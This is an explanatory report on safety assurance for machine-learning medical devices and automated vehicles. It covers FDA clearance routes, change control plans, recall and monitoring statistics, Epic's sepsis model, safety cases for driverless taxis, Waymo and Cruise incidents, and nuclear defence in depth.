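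*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) counted 168 machine learning-enabled devices authorised in 2024, of which 159 came through the 510(k) route. The other nine had no suitable predicate and went through the De Novo route, where the median review took 372 days, compared with 151 days for 510(k). None went through premarket approval, the stricter route for high-risk devices.

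Substantial equivalence resembles the reasoning that Downer attributes to aviation regulators, who expect a new airliner to be about as reliable as its predecessors. But those predecessors have flown for many millions of hours, while half of the predicates for the 2024 devices had been on the market for 2.2 years or less. About a third of the predicates, 50 of 141, were not machine-learning devices, so even a long record would be little evidence of how a learned model fails.

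The records are also hard to interpret. Suppose hospitals have used a predicate on 400,000 scans with no reported failures. If staff had checked every result, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 130,000. If they had confirmed the diagnosis for only 1 scan in 100, chosen at random, the limit would be about 1 in 1,300.

The manufacturer also does not have to show that the predicate has performed well in use. The predicate may itself have entered the market because it resembled an earlier device, and small differences can accumulate along the chain. In 2013, Ardaugh and colleagues traced the chain of predicates behind a metal hip implant that its maker had recalled in 2010, and found 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades.

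Manufacturers do supply other evidence, often from tests on stored images. But *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) points out that 510(k) clearance does not require a prospective test on people, in which researchers enrol patients and then follow them over time. By July 2023 the FDA had cleared 691 AI devices, and only six of their public summaries reported a randomised trial. Clearance tells a hospital that the FDA found a device comparable to an earlier one, but not whether the earlier one had a good record.

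### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with a device. The manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without another application. The FDA's current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which has the same three-part plan and six worked scenarios as the December 2024 edition.

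The plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists every change the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For example, the manufacturer might retrain the model on new data to improve accuracy, allow the software to accept images from more scanners, or improve performance for a group of patients the device already covers. The description must also state whether the software will update itself or people will update it, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

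The modification protocol then sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the test data should stay sequestered, or locked away from the developers. Otherwise a manufacturer could keep retraining until a version happened to pass. If 20 versions were no better than the original, and each had a 5 per cent chance of looking better by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. (This treats the 20 results as independent.)

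Finally, the manufacturer uses the impact assessment to weigh the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. If the manufacturer can make or omit each of six changes, the plan permits 2⁶ = 64 versions of the device.

Changes must keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer that wants to alter the plan itself will generally need a new submission, and the same is likely if it makes a listed change by an unlisted method. The FDA's hypothetical scenarios show where it draws the line:

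| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Images from heat-sensing cameras; a version for patients to use themselves |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining to catch more misplaced tubes; use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung on the same X-rays, even with equal accuracy |
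| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |

A company that departs from its plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it.

### A patient monitor, retrained

Another of the FDA's scenarios concerns intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms without making it noticeably worse at detecting real emergencies. The FDA leaves the figures blank, but the original device might, for example, detect 90 per cent of emergencies, and the plan might allow that rate to fall by no more than two percentage points.

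The manufacturer tests the retrained model on 1,000 emergencies and it detects 905. The standard error is

√(0.905 × 0.095 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0093,

so the manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at least 0.905 − 1.645 × 0.0093, or about 89 per cent. That is above the limit of 88. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can update the labelling, tell users and release the new version without asking the FDA again. With only 200 emergencies, the same detection rate would give a lower limit of about 87 per cent, and the update would fail.

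In the FDA's scenario, the manufacturer compares each version with the original device, which prevents a gradual decline in detection. If it could compare each version with the previous one instead, five updates that each lowered detection by two percentage points could reduce it from 90 per cent to 80.

The FDA then supposes that retraining unexpectedly produces a model that can predict that a patient will become unstable. This might be very useful, but the manufacturer can't advertise it without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The FDA could approve the earlier change before the new model existed only because the manufacturer had specified what would improve, what must not get worse and how to check both, which nobody can do for a change they haven't thought of.

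A listed change can also cause an unlisted failure. Suppose that after retraining, detection rises from 90 to 92 per cent for most patients but falls to 60 per cent for a group that accounts for one emergency in 20. The overall rate is

0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 60 = 90.4 per cent,

which would pass the test in the example. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will detect changes in performance for particular groups, but somebody still has to choose which groups to examine. It also asks whether they can return devices to an earlier version. Going back can undo a new fault whatever its cause, as long as somebody has noticed it.

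These updates also complicate equivalence. A competitor that uses the monitor as a predicate must compare its product with the version from before any changes under the plan, even if hospitals have used only the updated version for years. The updated version can serve as a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. The provider of a high-risk system, a category that includes much medical AI, must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider had not planned at the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at that assessment.

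The Act requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical means of keeping the system compliant. Unlike the FDA, it doesn't prescribe a separate protocol and impact assessment. The main limitation of both approaches is that an assessor can examine only the changes the provider has described. The Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to medical devices before August 2027, so there is no record yet of how assessors will use this rule.

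### How many devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 devices (5.4 per cent) had a plan. The count of devices authorised in 2024 gives a much higher share, 28 of 168 (16.7 per cent). The numbers of plans are compatible, since 28 in one year fits within 43 in three. But Dabek and colleagues found an average of about 265 devices a year, compared with 168 in the 2024 count, so much of the difference in share probably comes from which devices each study included.

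Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers to wider use have not been identified. Hospitals can't always find out what an approved plan allows. Public documents listed the planned changes for 90 per cent of the plans and, for 74 per cent, described how the manufacturer would notify users.

### What recalls show

Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3 per cent) accounted for 182 recall events, of which 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. A recall often means a repair or a software correction, and the device may stay in use.

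Of the 182 events, 79 (43 per cent) happened within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for all 510(k) devices. This does not mean that 43 per cent of devices failed in their first year. Many AI devices were also new, and a device cleared ten months earlier can have only early recalls, which inflates the figure. Lee and colleagues also give estimates that allow for the different lengths of follow-up:

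| Time since clearance | Devices with no recall so far | Average loss per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96.6% | 3.4 points |
| 3 years | 93.5% | about 1.6 points |
| 5 years | 91.8% | about 0.9 points |

First recalls were therefore still about twice as frequent in the first year as in the next two. This is what one would expect if clearance misses faults that soon appear in ordinary use.

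Better testing before clearance might catch some of them. In the same study, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.6 to 4.7. But in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found much weaker evidence of a link. They examined 903 devices, and manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. Devices with no information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as devices with published studies, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that missing information was associated with more recalls.

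Both studies depend on what manufacturers made public, and a company may have tested a device without saying so. Recalls also don't measure AI failures specifically. Many of these devices are scanners or other machines with a learned component, and one recall concerned lubricating grease that could leave marks on images of the head. A manufacturer may also fix a poor model in a routine update without a recall.

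### Why reports of harm miss AI errors

US manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. Of the 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023, only 36 had reports in the FDA's database. Those 36 accounted for 489 reports: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices may have caused no harm, or they may have caused harm that nobody traced to them.

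Even when a problem is reported, it may not be clear from the report whether the AI was at fault. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that 108 might involve the AI, but 148 others contained too little information to tell.

As with drugs, much of the harm from diagnostic software goes unreported, and a drop in the software's accuracy is also hard to recognise from individual cases. Software that detects 90 per cent of strokes will miss 10 in every 100, as its labelling may state. If a new scanner reduces the detection rate to 80 per cent, the software will miss 20. Each additional miss looks like an expected one, so a doctor who sees a single case has no reason to report a malfunction. The FDA asks manufacturers who submit a plan how they will track misdiagnoses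 that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event.

In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, extended its problem-reporting network to AI errors (ECRI, 2026). A dedicated channel should make it easier for staff to report mistakes they recognise. It will not help them notice that ordinary-looking mistakes have become more common, because that requires counting correct results as well as wrong ones.

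### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

A well-known example of distribution shift in medicine involves software that the FDA had not cleared. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, used records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015 to build a model that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Random scores would give 50 per cent. Epic's documents reported 76 to 83 per cent, but the figure in Michigan was 63 per cent.

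Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 per cent. It gave alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to respond to about eight alerts to find one case.

Distribution shift was probably only part of the reason. Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it.

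The pandemic was a clearer case, because the patients changed while the model stayed the same. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent after the first COVID-19 cases arrived. Some of those patients may have had sepsis, which COVID-19 can cause. The University of Michigan's hospital turned off its alerts in April 2020 because so many were spurious.

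Epic overhauled the model in 2022, according to the health news site STAT. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues reported that the original version had done little better than chance when they counted only its scores from before doctors began to suspect sepsis. Part of its apparent accuracy had come from signs that doctors were already responding to suspected sepsis.

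Training the model at each hospital should reduce the mismatch between the training data and the patients. But the hospitals will then have different models, so good results at one are weaker evidence about the others. The FDA's change plans can permit this kind of local adaptation.

### Monitoring for a decline in performance

To find out whether a model has become less accurate, a hospital must compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses. Suppose the detection rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of noticing this, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the hospital needs roughly

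[1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 85

patients who really have the disease. If 1 patient in 100 has it, staff must establish the true diagnosis of about 8,500 people. For a slow-growing cancer, they may have to wait a year or more to learn whether a patient with a negative result was healthy.

Hospitals rarely investigate every patient, and they tend to investigate those the software has flagged. Imagine that 1,000 patients have a disease and the software detects 800. Doctors confirm all 800 but discover only 50 of the 200 missed cases. The detection rate will appear to be 800 / 850, or 94 per cent, when it is really 80 per cent. To avoid this error, the hospital can investigate a random sample of the patients the software did not flag, but that costs money and may involve unnecessary tests.

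A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. If a nurse responds to a sepsis alert by getting the patient treated, and sepsis never develops, the records will show an alert without a case of sepsis.

Without confirmed diagnoses, engineers can still monitor the model's inputs and outputs. The jump in sepsis alerts during the pandemic was visible immediately. But a change in the data may be harmless, and accuracy can fall without any visible change in the data. For example, a new treatment might alter what a blood test implies about a patient's prognosis while the test results look the same. An input monitor also can't detect anything the hospital doesn't record, just as aviation's monitors can't detect a variable that engineers left out of the operating domain.

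### Who should do the monitoring

In 2025, the FDA asked for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in use, with responses due by 1 December (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*). Manufacturers argued for using their existing quality controls, such as complaint handling (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). Those controls work best for faults that users notice and complain about.

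Many hospitals lack the resources to evaluate or monitor AI tools, according to comments reported by MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association wanted the FDA to add AI-specific risks to adverse event reporting and to make manufacturers responsible for more of the monitoring. Manufacturers can combine results from many hospitals, but the confirmed diagnoses are in the hospitals' records, so neither can monitor the tools well alone.

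The FDA has not yet finalized its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which has been in draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency aims to complete it in fiscal year 2027. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also began consulting on devices built on generative AI, whose range of possible answers is much harder to test.

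More than 1,600 authorised AI devices are already available. On 3 December 2026 ECRI announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. The project will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*). It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so results will not be available soon.

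In a talk covered by Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide who has authority over a tool before introducing it. He also doubted that requiring a clinician to look at each X-ray offers much protection if nobody checks how often the clinician catches the software's mistakes. A hospital that has already decided who can suspend a tool can act on a suspicious run of errors before anyone has worked out the cause.

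## How do developers of automated vehicles argue for safety on open roads?

A developer can confine a driverless taxi to certain streets, speeds and weather, but cannot control what happens there. Other drivers break the rules, police officers wave traffic through red lights, and children run out from between parked cars. These limits, called the operational design domain, therefore leave most of the dangerous situations undescribed. Developers can follow the standard ISO 21448, which explains how to search for situations that nobody has listed. Many also write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment.

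### Searching for dangerous situations

ISO 21448, published in 2022, concerns harm from a vehicle in which nothing has broken. (An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults.) If a camera cannot pick out a white lorry against a bright sky, the standard calls the camera's weakness a functional insufficiency and the bright sky a triggering condition. It divides the situations a vehicle may meet into four groups:

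| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian on a marked crossing at noon, whom the car has stopped for in every test | A low sun, which engineers know can blind the camera |
| Unknown | A strange-looking vehicle that nobody tested and the car would handle well | A situation that nobody has thought of and the car would handle badly |

Developers begin with known hazards. For each one, they improve a sensor, slow the car down or exclude the hazardous situation from the car's operating domain, then test the result. To find unknown hazards, they need situations that no engineer selected, so they drive long distances on ordinary roads, vary simulated traffic at random and study recordings of human drivers. They can then deal with any hazard they find in the same way as the known ones.

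Nobody can count the unknown hazards that remain. Developers instead set an acceptance criterion, the highest rate of harm they will tolerate, and work out how much testing would show that the car meets it. They can shorten the testing by counting dangerous behaviour rather than injuries:

acceptable rate of the behaviour = acceptable rate of harm / chance that the behaviour causes harm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a car sometimes brakes hard needlessly and that 1 in 100 of these stops injures somebody in the car behind. If the developer will accept one such injury per 100 million miles, the car may brake needlessly once per million miles. By the rule of three, 3 million miles without a needless stop would be enough to show this, while showing the injury rate directly would take 300 million miles without an injury. The test covers needless braking from any cause, but the developer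 has to think of counting it and needs separate evidence for the 1 in 100 figure.

Finding and fixing hazards also may not reduce the danger much. Imagine two cars that each meet an unlisted dangerous situation once per 10,000 miles on average. Car A has 100 such situations, each arising once per million miles, and car B has 100,000, each arising once per billion miles. Both developers drive 10 million miles and fix every situation perfectly when it first appears. The chance that a given situation is still undiscovered is then e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, for car A, and e⁻⁰·⁰¹, or 99 per cent, for car B. Car A's developer has almost certainly found all 100 situations, while car B's developer has fixed about 1,000 and the car still meets unlisted dangerous situations only about 1 per cent less often than before.

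Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the second pattern a heavy tail. Developers can at least tell which pattern they face, because nearly every surprise with car B is new, even at the end of the test, which would keep a Good-Turing estimate high.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

Even a good test result doesn't show whether the test roads resembled the ones customers will use, or whether later software behaves the same way. A safety case is meant to bring together the answers to questions like these. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

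Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety cases for the British government's defence laboratory, build each one from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence is factual material such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. "The system is adequately safe" is too vague to check, so Bloomfield and colleagues divide it into smaller claims until evidence bears directly on each. They must justify each division with a side claim, for instance that the smaller claims leave nothing out.

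The writers also record defeaters, which are reasons for doubt. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim, while a rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false.

Here is a very short case for the claim that a driverless taxi poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians on one city's streets, in daylight and dry weather:

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
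| The taxi detects pedestrians in time to stop | 30,000 recorded encounters without a miss | The recordings may leave out some pedestrians |
| Once it has detected somebody, it avoids them | Track tests and simulation | Worn asphalt may grip less well than the test track |
| It pulls over if rain begins | 500 trials with artificial rain | Real rain may start more gradually |
| Side claim: together, these cover every way the taxi could seriously hurt a pedestrian | Hazard analysis | The analysis may have missed something |

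By the rule of three, the 30,000 encounters put the rate of missed pedestrians below 1 in 10,000. But suppose a reviewer learns that the testers looked for pedestrians only in clips where the taxi's own sensors had registered something. The count would then leave out anyone the taxi missed completely. This discovery is an undercutting defeater, because the claim may still be true but the 30,000 encounters no longer support it.

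To settle the doubt, staff watch randomly chosen video from a separate camera and find 400 pedestrians, two of whom the taxi missed. The estimated miss rate is now 1 in 200, and even the low end of the 95 per cent interval, about 1 in 1,650, is well above the claimed limit, so the developer has a rebutting defeater. It can't keep the claim and the evidence as they stand, but it can improve the detector or lower the taxi's speed so that a late detection still leaves time to stop.

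The side claim in the last row is the hardest to defend, because it says that a list is complete.

### Surprises as evidence against the argument

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies this approach to vehicles that drive without human supervision. The developer must argue that the risk is acceptable, and an independent assessor reviews the argument. The standard sets no pass mark or required number of test miles. It also lists many hazards and common mistakes, which developers must consider where they apply.

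Under UL 4600, developers use safety performance indicators to keep testing the argument after release. Each indicator attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has to treat the claim as doubtful and investigate the cause, even if nobody was hurt.

Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a taxi illegally passes a stopped school bus no more than once in 100,000 encounters. At that rate, taxis would commit an average of 0.2 violations in 20,000 encounters. The chance of at least one violation would be about 18 per cent, so the claim could still be true if one occurred. But the chance of two or more would be below 2 per cent, so a second violation would be strong evidence against the claim.

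The developer can reach that conclusion before anyone knows why the taxis passed the school buses, so an indicator can reveal a failure mode that nobody had listed. This works only if someone has written a claim about school buses and the company records violations as well as crashes. An unexpected event that no other claim covers is still evidence against the separate claim that the hazard analysis was complete.

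### When a safety case is only paperwork

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Escaped fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the safety case became a formality, and BAE left about 40 per cent of the listed hazards unresolved. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would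 look for danger.

The main criticism of the method is that a team trying to show that a vehicle is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is. A company waiting to launch a product has a further reason to do so.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby responded in 2020 with a proposal called Assurance 2.0. They want writers of a safety case to search actively for defeaters, which are doubts that could undermine the argument, and to keep them in the case with the replies. A reviewer can then see which doubts the writers considered and why they dismissed them. The case is ready when no remaining doubt could change the decision. They also want writers to ask whether a piece of evidence would look any different if the claim were false. The 30,000 pedestrian encounters fail that test, because the testers' method would have produced a nearly clean record for a bad detector too.

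In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tried to make the search for doubts about safety arguments more systematic. They gathered these doubts, called defeaters, from six safety arguments, including their own work on small drones, and sorted them into seven categories, such as faulty logic, unexpected operating conditions and weak evidence. For example, if a drone's safety case relies on a learned model of the wind, a reviewer checking for weak evidence would ask whether the training data included gusts around tall buildings.

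Six arguments are a small sample, and Gohar and colleagues warn that categories drawn from published work may miss new kinds of problem. They tried the scheme only on their own drone project, so it is unclear how much it would help other teams. Neither proposal gives a reviewer the authority to delay a launch. Several people, including an independent adviser, had to accept the Nimrod's safety case.

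### Waymo's crash record

The driverless taxi company Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, uses a safety case to judge whether its system is ready for release. It treats its crash record as a later check on that judgement. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo reports these crash rates per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
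|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human rate in the first row, because a federal study estimated that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the difference about 74 per cent. Waymo does not make this adjustment in the other two rows.

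The figures imply that Waymo had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The 95 per cent interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 per cent.

An independent study supports the general finding. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used companies' reports from 2021 to 2024 to count crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and the small sample from Austin showed no reduction. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company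 because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

Critics of these results point out that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is an easier standard than a sober professional. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes objects that a single incident makes up a third of the statistical case. If the comparison rests on three crashes, the ride-hail rate would have produced two. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the comparison can't show whether Waymo is better or worse than ride-hail drivers. Three crashes are still enough to distinguish Waymo from drivers who would have had 58.

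Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed even with no deaths, but Koopman thinks a billion miles are necessary, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. He also points out that most of the driving has been in places with good conditions. Neither side of Waymo's comparison includes much driving in snow. The figures combine many versions of the software, so they describe the latest version only if it is at least as safe as the earlier ones.

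Even so, there is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis have had fewer injury crashes on city streets. The differences are too large to be due to chance, and they appear in several cities and with more than one method.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi then pulled over, as it was designed to do after one. It dragged the woman, who was still underneath, about 20 feet, and California then banned Cruise's driverless cars, as *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record* recounts.

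Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, because a car stopped in traffic endangers others. Cruise had planned for collisions, but its software did not recognise one in which moving the car would injure somebody further. This accident could happen even if the first three claims in the short safety case for a taxi were all true. It would disprove the side claim that those claims covered every way the taxi could hurt a pedestrian.

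Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them still after a similar impact. It estimated that, without the change, such a collision could cause serious injury once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The chance of such a collision over that distance was between 5 and 39 per cent, so a second test of the same length would probably have missed the problem.

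California's regulator said that Cruise had not at first shown it the part of the video in which the taxi dragged the woman. Regulators cannot learn much from an unexpected failure if the company does not show it to them. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo's recalls

American drivers are taught that they must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's taxis sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus, then drove past. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a taxi going around a stopped bus. Waymo issued a recall in December, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). The company said it had already updated the software on all of them in November.

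Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the software update. In November 2026 the agency opened a formal query into whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, so outsiders cannot work out how often the taxis commit school bus violations or whether the rate has fallen.

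A taxi that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to Waymo's crash figures. An indicator that counted such violations would reveal the problem before a child was hurt. The repair also needs its own argument, and Bloomfield and colleagues treat an update as a separate part of the safety case, in which the developer must show that the change is the right one and that engineers have made it correctly.

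Waymo has had similar trouble on freeways. It issued a recall in June 2026 after taxis drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November California barred its taxis from freeways. The state's motor vehicle department said three had entered construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

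Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for vehicles entering closed freeway lanes and one for vehicles failing to stay stopped when police gave hand signals. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries, and it was still working on a remedy. Its published comparison covers only surface streets because it has driven too few miles on freeways, so its good record in cities provides little evidence about whether it was ready to add freeways to the domain.

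### What regulators ask for

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA deals with problems in automated driving largely through crash reports, investigations and recalls. In many other countries, an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. That authority can examine a safety case, since no fixed set of tests could cover the open road.

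In June 2026 the United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. The manufacturer must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, show that its simulations and other tests are credible, and monitor and report on performance after release. The automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules rely on a safety case instead of a single performance score, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the January draft.

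"Competent" can be interpreted in different ways. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have manufacturers explain how they apply the standard and let them either compare the system with a model driver or assess its behaviour. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement with evidence that is hard to compare.

The rules exist in two versions. One is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States and China would have to put into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The official treaty notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives member countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027. UN News had expected the process to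 take about a month.

Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. A guidance document from November 2026 covers the structure of a safety case and monitoring after release. In October, NHTSA sent the UN group a list of possible further chapters (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Besides safety cases, the list includes work zones and interactions with emergency responders, both of which Waymo's taxis had already handled badly on public roads.

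## Which design measures limit harm from a failure nobody foresaw?

A car travelling at 20 miles per hour has 44 per cent of the kinetic energy it would have at 30, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. The lower speed makes a collision less harmful whether the cause is sun glare, a software error or something nobody has thought of. Engineers have several other measures that limit harm whatever its cause, but each relies on some assumptions.

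A speed limit reduces harm only if moving slowly is safe, which may not be true on a freeway. Engineers can also limit how much a component can do. For example, Boeing's revised MCAS software on the 737 MAX cannot overpower the pilot, which limits the damage from any wrong command if the pilot responds correctly.

A safety margin makes a structure stronger than the expected loads require, so it can survive an unusually strong gust or a weak batch of metal. But a margin protects only against the kind of failure it was designed for, and the Comet's margin against bursting did not protect it from fatigue.

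Containment puts a barrier around whatever might escape. A reactor's containment is meant to hold radioactive material no matter which pipe has burst. Its designers have to assume a maximum pressure, and they may rely on pumps or vents to keep the pressure below it.

Physical separation stops one event from destroying both a part and its backup. Butler and Finelli think it is reasonable to assume that hardware faults in duplicate computers are independent if the computers have separate housings, separate power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. But separation doesn't protect against an event that reaches every location or a design error that all the copies share.

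### How nuclear engineers use probability and layers

Nuclear engineers combine these measures in defence in depth, a series of protective layers, each meant to work if the previous ones fail. They also use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often accidents will happen. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) task force recommended keeping defence in depth as the main organising principle and using risk assessment to support it, according to the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019).

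In a risk assessment, analysts list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each occurs. They then multiply by the chance that each protection fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years. It has three diesel generators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing to start. If all three fail, there is a 1 in 5 chance that staff cannot restore power before the fuel melts. If the generators fail independently, the fuel melts with a frequency of

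1/20 × (1/100)³ × 1/5 = 10⁻⁸ per year,

or once in 100 million years.

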